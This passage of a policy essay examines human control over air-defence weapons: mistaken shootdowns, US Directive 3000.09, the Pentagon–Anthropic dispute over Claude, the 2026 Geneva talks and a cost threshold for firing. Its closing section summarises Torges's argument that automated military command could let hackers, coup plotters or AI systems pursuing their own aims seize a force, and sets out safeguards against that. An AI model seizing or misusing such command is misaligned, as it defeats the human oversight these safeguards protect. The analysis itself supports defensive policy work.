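Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's approach, lost contact could count as a change of setting. A battery might be allowed to use automatic mode against ballistic missiles while it receives the shared air picture, but have to return to manual mode if it loses the picture. That would protect friendly aircraft but weaken the defence during the heaviest attacks, when links are most likely to fail.

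### A false report and the people who checked it

People also review the intelligence that leads to an order to use force, and they usually have more time to do so. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an analyst used AI to produce a US intelligence report which falsely warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, CNN revealed in September (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

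The analyst worked for Special Operations Command and had asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). The analyst then used AI to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials checked the underlying intelligence and found the mistake.

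CNN relied on four people familiar with the episode, and two of them described the boarding preparations. The Pentagon did not respond to requests for comment. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying.

Human review failed at first and then worked. The analyst accepted the chatbot's conclusion, and everyone who received the report apparently took it for ordinary intelligence because its format was familiar. The officials who stopped the operation went back to the evidence. Their review would have added no protection if they had only approved the finished report. The admiral in Bahrain gave that kind of approval in the *Vincennes* case.

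Researchers at Wharton, a US business school, found in January 2026 that users of language models sometimes follow an answer they know is wrong (Defense One, 2026). A single error caught in review cannot show how often military reviewers do the same, but it does show that review can succeed when people have the original material and time to read it. A ship moves slowly enough to allow that time, but a missile is usually too fast.

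The same kind of error could still affect air defence crews. The crew that shot down PS752 had reportedly received several warnings of cruise missiles that did not exist. If an AI-written report led a headquarters to issue such a warning, the crew would hear an ordinary alert and have no way to examine the intelligence behind it. The headquarters would have to check that intelligence before issuing the warning. According to Schuler, CNN found that the US military had no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

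### The American directive

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, is the main American rule on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) quotes its definition, which covers any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention" by an operator. Patriot's automatic mode appears to fit this definition, even when a soldier is watching and can stop it.

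The directive does not ban such weapons, but it requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This wording is looser than "meaningful human control", because a commander may exercise judgement when deciding where and when to switch a weapon on, without approving each target. Developers must test weapons against realistic enemy countermeasures. A weapon must also finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request further instructions.

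New autonomous weapons normally need approval from senior officials, but the directive exempts certain defensive ones. According to DefenseScoop (2023), these include operator-supervised systems that engage "materiel targets" to intercept time-critical or saturation attacks on installations and their personnel. A saturation attack sends more weapons than the defenders can handle one at a time. Similar exemptions cover systems that defend crewed vehicles and ships, or drones on operations. Exempt systems must still meet the requirements for testing and human judgement.

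The exemption follows the argument from speed and low risk quite closely and has the same weakness. On an ordinary reading, an aircraft is materiel even when people are inside it. The Department of Defense's previous version excluded "selecting humans as targets", which does not clearly settle the matter either. The Army's rule that crews must engage aircraft manually therefore gives friendly pilots and airline passengers more protection than the exemption's wording.

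The exemption's scope is also uncertain. It would easily cover a gun defending a base, but Golden Dome's orbital interceptors would defend a whole country and might not count as protection for an installation.

The previous version also barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle, if it lost communications, from selecting and engaging targets that an authorised person had not already chosen. The Army gives isolated crews more freedom, which makes sense insofar as a crew includes someone who can judge a new situation.

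#### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives the deadline as early September. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is the latest public version.

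Under the order, the Pentagon must review the new directive every year and ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command, according to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026). The summary does not explain how the chain-of-command requirement applies when a weapon can no longer receive orders.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, about the risks that a quick rewrite could pose to American and allied troops. He asked how the Pentagon would limit them if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. People disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means, and *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the existing definitions.

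### Missile defence in the Anthropic dispute

That disagreement had already contributed to a public fight between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic's contracts barred the military from using Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose.

The two sides disagree about what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said about missile defence during the talks. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, had asked whether the company's restrictions would stop Claude from helping to defeat missiles heading for the United States. According to people familiar with the administration, cited in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026), Amodei answered that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during such an attack. Anthropic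 called that account "patently false" and said every version of its proposed contract would have allowed missile defence.

The accounts also differ on the weapon and the date. Albergotti describes hypersonic missiles and an exchange in early December 2025, while the Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026) describes an intercontinental ballistic missile and a meeting in January. There may have been two conversations, or people may have remembered a single conversation differently.

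Michael's later account supports part of Anthropic's version. In a podcast quoted in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he described asking about a Chinese hypersonic missile that left only 90 seconds to respond. He said Anthropic offered an exception for that case and another for drone swarms. He turned the offer down because he could not predict every use the military might have for AI over the next 20 years. His remarks do not rule out the answer that officials attributed to Amodei, but they make it hard to maintain that Anthropic refused to support missile defence.

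Anthropic and Michael disagreed mainly about how to write the rule. Anthropic wanted a general restriction with exceptions, much as Amoroso and Tamburrini propose for states, while Michael wanted a general permission limited by law. His objection has some merit, since a commander cannot renegotiate a contract during an attack. But a list of exceptions can work if the parties agree on it beforehand, and Directive 3000.09 contains one.

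Michael's missile scenario also shows only that some automation is necessary. He argued that automatic fire in space would carry little risk because the interceptor would be aiming at "something that's trying to get you". This assumes that the target has been classified correctly. Amodei objected on grounds of reliability, writing in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that the most advanced AI systems were "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". Patriot has fired automatically for decades without a language model, and the public accounts do not explain what Claude would have done during those 90 seconds.

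The talks broke down in late February 2026. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude but gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic said it would sue.

### The Red Cross position and the Geneva talks

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has called for a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC wants limits on the kinds of target and on the duration, area and scale of use. It would allow their use only where no civilians are present and a person can supervise the weapon and intervene in time.

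These limits would allow some automatic air defence. A warship's gun that fires at incoming missiles in an empty stretch of sea could probably satisfy the limits. A battery in automatic mode beneath an airline route would have much more trouble doing so, even if its operators intended to hit only missiles.

Governments have discussed such rules since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states. By May 2025 their expert group's draft text referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase allows standards to differ between settings, but it also leaves room for disagreement about what a setting requires. In September 2026 the group adopted a report that *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes as heavily watered down.

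The treaty's members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do next. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that a group of seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding agreement. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing law covered autonomous weapons.

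Decisions required consensus, so a single state could block them. Løvold, who favours a treaty, followed the changes in the text. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. On the last night, the proposed protocol became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the text still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were gone by 3:30.

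The states agreed that the expert group would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, but left open whether it would be legally binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, according to JURIST.

The mandate gives the experts two more years to write down what human control should involve, but it commits no state to accept the result. Løvold concludes that supporters of binding rules will have to pursue them in another forum. The UN General Assembly can start treaty negotiations by majority vote, so neither Russia nor the United States could block them there. But a treaty they refused to join would not bind the crews of their Patriots, Buks and Tors.

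## What the cases share, and what each remedy costs

Rules on human control specify who must approve a shot. But in four of the seven mistaken shootdowns compared here, the people responsible for the launch already had the authority to fire and lacked correct information about the target.

| Case | What was disrupted | Who held authority | Information missing | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Nothing; the crew misreported their own data | The captain, with an admiral's agreement | Real altitude and IFF code | Fired on an airliner |
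| Tornado, 2003 | The battery's direct link to its battalion | The crew, in self-defence | Wider air picture, IFF reply | Fired on a friendly jet |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Nothing; radars reported a false missile | Command centre or battalion (accounts differ) | That no missile existed | Fired on a friendly jet |
| MH17, 2014 | The launcher seems to have worked without its battery | Unknown | Probably the search radar's picture and civil flight data | Fired on an airliner |
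| PS752, 2020 | The operator's message to the coordination centre | The coordination centre | The flight's identity and true direction | Fired on an airliner |
| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | IFF and, earlier that evening, Link 16 | The captain | The jets' friendly identity | Fired on friendly jets |
| Kuwait, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Fired on friendly jets |
| 11 September 2001 | Calls between leaders and agencies | The president and defense secretary | Which aircraft were hijacked, and that the last had crashed | No order to fire until too late |
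| Iraq, 1991 | Control centres and radars | National, sector and intercept centres | Shared air picture | Fired mostly without guidance |
| Venezuela, 2026 | Radars and perhaps links | Unknown | Probably warning of the raid and radar tracks | Hardly fired |
| Iran, 2025 and 2026 | Commanders, headquarters and radars | Unclear below the joint headquarters | Early-warning data | Few missiles fired in 2025, slightly better results in 2026 |

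Crews usually lacked an accurate air picture, both when they fired on a friend and when they failed to stop an attacker. The two kinds of case differ in whether anyone else had one. Near Tehran and in the Red Sea, other people had data showing that the aircraft was harmless, and on the *Vincennes* the right altitude was on a console beside the captain. In Iraq, the coalition had destroyed many of the radars that fed the network, so even perfect links would have carried little data. The same may be true of Venezuela and of Iran in 2025, though the evidence there is thinner.

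The table cannot show how often any arrangement works, because nobody investigates when a crew rightly holds its fire. The Kuwaiti row is nearly empty because neither government has published its findings. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reported that the US Congressional Research Service also counts the three F-15Es as losses to friendly fire, but this confirms only the outcome.

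### When firing is worth the risk

Suppose a crew can either fire or hold, and the target is either hostile or harmless. Let *p* be the probability that it is hostile, C_f the cost of hitting a friendly or civil aircraft, and C_m the cost of letting an attacker through. Firing is a mistake only if the target is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_f. Holding is a mistake only if the target is hostile, so its expected cost is *p* × C_m. Firing is the better choice when it costs less than holding, which means when

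*p* > C_f / (C_f + C_m).

The interceptor's accuracy does not affect this threshold if it is equally likely to hit a friendly target or an attacker, because missing more often reduces the risk and the benefit of firing in the same proportion. A shortage of interceptors would raise the threshold.

If hitting a friendly aircraft is four times as bad as missing an attacker, the threshold is 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8. The real ratio varies widely. The mistake over the Gulf in 1988 killed 290 people. The mistake over Kuwait killed nobody, and one of the pilots was flying over Iran about a month later when a missile hit his jet, according to CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026).

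Whether a crew reaches 0.8 depends on its information. Suppose half of all unidentified contacts are hostile, so the starting odds are even. With a shared air picture, 90 in every 100 hostile aircraft look hostile, and so do 10 in every 100 harmless ones. A hostile aircraft is then nine times as likely as a harmless one to look hostile, and this figure is called the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives odds of 9 to 1 that a contact that looks hostile is hostile. That is a probability of 0.9, which is above 0.8, so the crew should fire.

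A crew with only its own sensors still identifies 90 of the 100 hostile aircraft as hostile, but it now also mistakes 45 of the 100 harmless ones for hostile. The likelihood ratio falls to 2 and the probability that an aircraft identified as hostile really is hostile falls to 0.67, so the crew should hold fire. However, crew members who fear for their lives may treat a missed attacker as being as bad as a friendly loss. That lowers their threshold to 0.5, so they fire.

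The next table applies the original costs of 4 and 1 to 200 contacts, half of them hostile.

| | Harmless aircraft hit | Attackers let through | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared picture, crew fires at what looks hostile | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Local data only, crew holds | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Local data only, crew fires at what looks hostile | 45 | 10 | 190 |

Losing the shared picture doubles the harm even if the crew responds as well as it can, and if the crew is frightened, the harm nearly doubles again. Delegating authority lets the crew use local data to decide whether to fire or hold, but it does not restore the information lost with the shared picture.

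The crew's fear may still be reasonable. If its launcher is the last one protecting a city, losing it would do far more harm than the crew's deaths alone, and headquarters should have set C_m higher. A distant headquarters can make the opposite error. It may give too little weight to a missile that gets through, because it has to answer for any friendly aircraft its own side shoots down.

The starting odds that an aircraft is hostile matter as much as the evidence. Near a working airport, with one attacker for every 100 harmless aircraft, even the shared picture raises the probability that a given aircraft is hostile to only about 8 per cent. Evidence would justify a launch only if an attacker were more than 400 times as likely as an airliner to produce it.

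Captain Rogers of the *Vincennes* seems to have looked for proof that the aircraft was harmless, rather than proof that it was hostile. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, Admiral Crowe said that Rogers never got the clear evidence he thought he needed that the aircraft "had not come to participate in the ongoing surface action". Looking for such proof makes sense under the rule only if he already thought an attack very likely, or thought that missing one would be disastrous.

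A crew can also apply the right threshold to evidence that is weaker than it seems. *Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025) reported that the *Gettysburg* investigators blamed "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working properly. In the example, such a crew would assume a likelihood ratio of 9 when the true figure was 2, put the probability at 0.9, and fire.

### Naming successors

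A list of deputies requires almost no resources and lets a headquarters resume giving orders within hours. But a successor may lack the air picture, the staff or a working radio, and may have to use command posts that the enemy has already found. Ali Shadmani took over Iran's Central Headquarters on the first day of the June 2025 war and was dead within four days. Iran chose three to seven replacements for each sensitive post, but having more replacements does not make them harder for the enemy to find.

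The remedy is largely untested for air defence, because the head of Iran's national air defence survived both wars. It would probably help only modestly, because crews need answers from duty officers. Replacements at that level matter more than replacement generals, and they would have to know which weapons control status was in force, which friendly aircraft were flying and which equipment was faulty. The *Gettysburg*'s crew lost some of that knowledge even in an ordinary change of watch.

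### Delegating authority to crews

A crew that already has authority to fire can keep fighting when an enemy cuts its link to higher command. The U.S. Army's 2020 manual says that permission to engage "must be delegated to the lowest level possible" because integrated networks of sensors, weapons and command posts will provide many more ways to engage a target. This is a good reason to delegate to crews on the network, but a crew that loses its connection keeps the authority even though the reason no longer applies.

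The Tornado's loss shows the danger of delegation, since the Patriot crew had authority to fire in self-defence and knew little beyond what its own radar showed. Delegation suits the Avenger teams better because they can often see what they are shooting at. Commanders can also limit the danger by delegating authority only for some types of target, as the Army commonly does for ballistic missiles.

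Taking the authority back is harder, as Iran may have found with the attacks on Oman in 2026. Commanders could make a delegation expire after, say, six hours unless they renewed it. But if an enemy jammed the links for seven hours, commanders could not renew it, and the battery would lose its authority to fire.

### Dispersing headquarters and adding links

This remedy does the most to keep the shared picture available to a crew, because it protects information as well as authority. It is probably also the most expensive, because every extra headquarters needs staff, equipment and protection. A headquarters' radio signals may reveal its location, and two headquarters can give conflicting orders, as happened with the two groups of fighters over Washington on 11 September.

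Links can survive but be of little use, as some of Iraq's probably were in 1991. Spare sensors therefore matter as much as spare links, especially sensors that emit no signals, like the cameras Iran reportedly used in 2026.

A working link can also carry false data. The U.S. Army warns that advanced jamming can project false positions, speeds and altitudes to confuse radar operators. A network could then send a false track to every battery, and each crew might take the others' screens as confirmation. Something similar happened before the F/A-18 was lost in 2003, without enemy jamming.

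A cheaper improvement is to tell crews when their information has deteriorated. The Army requires units to follow set procedures for degraded communications until the network is working again, but a crew cannot start them if it doesn't know about the fault. On the *Gettysburg*, a warning on the operator's screen that IFF was unreliable might have helped more than another radio.

### Holding fire when cut off

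In the example, an isolated crew should hold its fire, because the loss is 100 if it does and 190 if it shoots at whatever looks hostile. In a heavy attack where four contacts in five are hostile, the starting odds that a contact is hostile are 4 to 1, and the weak local evidence doubles them to 8 to 1. The probability that the contact is hostile is then 0.89, so the same crew with the same sensors should fire. No single rule for crews that have lost communications suits both situations, which is a weakness of Iran's rule in 2020 and of the more permissive American one.

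A rule to hold fire also lets an enemy stop a launcher from firing by jamming it. The rule works only if crews obey it when they believe a missile is coming towards them, and the operator who shot down PS752 did not obey it.

Closing the airspace to civil flights makes it easier to decide whether to fire, because an unknown aircraft is then more likely to be hostile and a mistaken shot can no longer hit an airliner. Ukraine has kept its airspace closed since 2022, which has placed a heavy burden on travellers and airlines. A closure protects people only if the government orders it before its air defence crews start expecting an attack, which Iran did not do in 2020.

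### Handing the decision to software

Software can apply the 0.8 threshold as strictly to a missile aimed at its own radar as to any other target, because it has no fear of being killed. It also saves the seconds that people would need to decide. But it is hard to know how far to trust its classifications. Nine of Patriot's 11 engagements in 2003 were against real missiles, a share of 0.82, just above the threshold. If a friendly loss is five times as bad as a missed attacker, rather than four times, the threshold rises to 0.83 and firing on every such classification is no longer worthwhile. Eleven engagements are too few to measure reliability, but a commander at the start of a war may have no better figures.

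Under a proposal in an article from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, the software's autonomy would depend on the stakes of each action. The system could act alone when the stakes were low and the action reversible, for example to collect more sensor data. A person would have to authorise a strike that risked irreversible harm, and the system would hand decisions to a person whenever trust in its inputs dropped. The operator would see only four outcomes: act, hand to a human, hold or abort.

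Requiring human approval for irreversible actions is sensible for a drone that can circle while somebody decides. In air defence almost every launch is irreversible, so the rule would require approval for nearly all of them, including shots at ballistic missiles that leave no time for it. Handing control to a person when the inputs look doubtful works only if that person has better information. An isolated operator would have the same faulty data and less time to act.

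*AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the AI policy institute IAPS, warns that software that only advises can also lead to misidentified targets, even when a person is formally in control. Its recommendations include purchasing standards for reliability and for how well people can monitor a system. The monitoring standard seems particularly useful for air defence, since hidden faults contributed to both the Tornado and the *Gettysburg* shootdowns.

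### Torges on single points of failure

A crew that misjudges a target fires only its own battery, but a single error or intrusion could affect hundreds of launchers if they all take their orders from the same software. Torges (2026) applied this worry to whole armed forces in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, an article for Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI.

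His argument starts with how orders pass down a chain of command. A commander gives a broad order, such as to take an island, and each level below breaks it into smaller ones until somebody steers a ship or fires a weapon. People have to obey for this to work, but they keep a little independence. They can question an order that does not fit what they see, carry it out slowly, or refuse it if it is plainly illegal. A corrupt or mistaken order therefore does not automatically spread to everyone below.

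Torges thinks automation could remove this protection. Armed forces are already developing drones, directed from a single crewed aircraft, to replace human wingmen who could have objected. A lead drone could take over coordination next, and machines could then replace people at higher levels. In the extreme case, one person would command a network that carried out every order. The danger grows well before that point, because it depends on how few people or machines control a decisive share of the force. Military competition makes this process hard to resist, since a country may feel obliged to match a rival that has automated.

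He identifies three ways such control could go wrong. An outside enemy could hack a central part of the network, an insider could use it to stage a coup, or the AI systems could make catastrophic mistakes or pursue aims of their own. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* also discusses the coup scenario and describes an extreme case in which one person has access to millions of superintelligent systems.

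Nuclear forces also put enormous power in a few hands, and Torges takes three kinds of safeguard from them:

- **Integrity of command** makes sure that forces act only on genuine orders, through cryptographic authentication and hardened communications.
- **Containment** limits how much of the force any one person or machine can reach, and avoids a weakness that all parts share.
- **Soundness of command** checks the orders themselves, by requiring more than one party to commit the force or by letting subordinates refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality.

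Commanders have good reason to adopt integrity and containment, which protect their control. Torges expects them to often resist soundness, which limits what they can do and usually needs their consent.

#### How well the argument fits air defence

One crew near Tehran killed 176 people, so Torges's claim that no single mistake or illegal order can cause catastrophe in today's armed forces is true only of catastrophes on the scale of a coup or a lost war. Air defence missiles are also of little use for seizing a government. An enemy who captured an air defence network could fire on the country's own aircraft, but might gain more by sending every battery a false order to hold fire, which crews could easily mistake for caution.

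Integrity of command would protect against that false order, but it would probably have prevented none of the mistaken shootdowns whose causes are known. Investigators attributed none of them to a forged order. The people who fired had false information about the target, and acted on genuine orders or their own decision. Authentication can prove that a track came from a friendly radar, but not that there is a missile where the radar shows one.

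Containment is a closer fit, but it has a drawback that matters especially in air defence. Suppose each control centre commands an equal share of the force, and an attacker has an independent 10 per cent chance of taking over each one.

| Control centres | Chance of losing most of the force | Chance of losing at least one part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 27% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 41% |

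Dividing control makes a collapse of the whole force much less likely, as Torges argues, but it makes a local gap more likely. A gap may be all an attacker needs, since the Americans in Venezuela opened only a corridor for their helicopters. Dividing control still seems worthwhile, because neighbouring batteries may cover a gap but nobody can cover for a whole network. The benefit disappears if all five centres run the same flawed software, because one attack could then take over all of them.

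Requiring a second party to confirm a target suits a slow decision about an airliner much better than a fast one about a missile. The 1959 plan for nuclear-armed British interceptors required both the Royal Air Force and an American commander to identify a target as hostile. The second party needs time, which a missile crew seldom has. It also needs its own information, which the admiral in the *Vincennes* case lacked.

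The independence that Torges wants to preserve has both helped and done harm. On 11 September, officers at NEADS held back a shootdown order when no hijacked aircraft was left in the air. An automated chain would have sent it to the pilots at once. Independence also let Iraqi crews keep fighting through local networks after they lost their control centres. But the operator near Tehran used his independence to break a rule when he fired on Flight PS752. A launcher that always followed that rule would not have fired.

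Torges's point about incentives also seems to hold for air defence, where commanders have been readier to restrict crews than themselves. After the F/A-18 was lost in 2003, the US Air Force quickly made Patriot crews ask for approval before every shot. Making leaders get a second opinion before their own orders take effect is harder. On 11 September, the Andrews fighters took off with permission to shoot on instructions that reportedly came from the vice president, and the president said he had not known about them.
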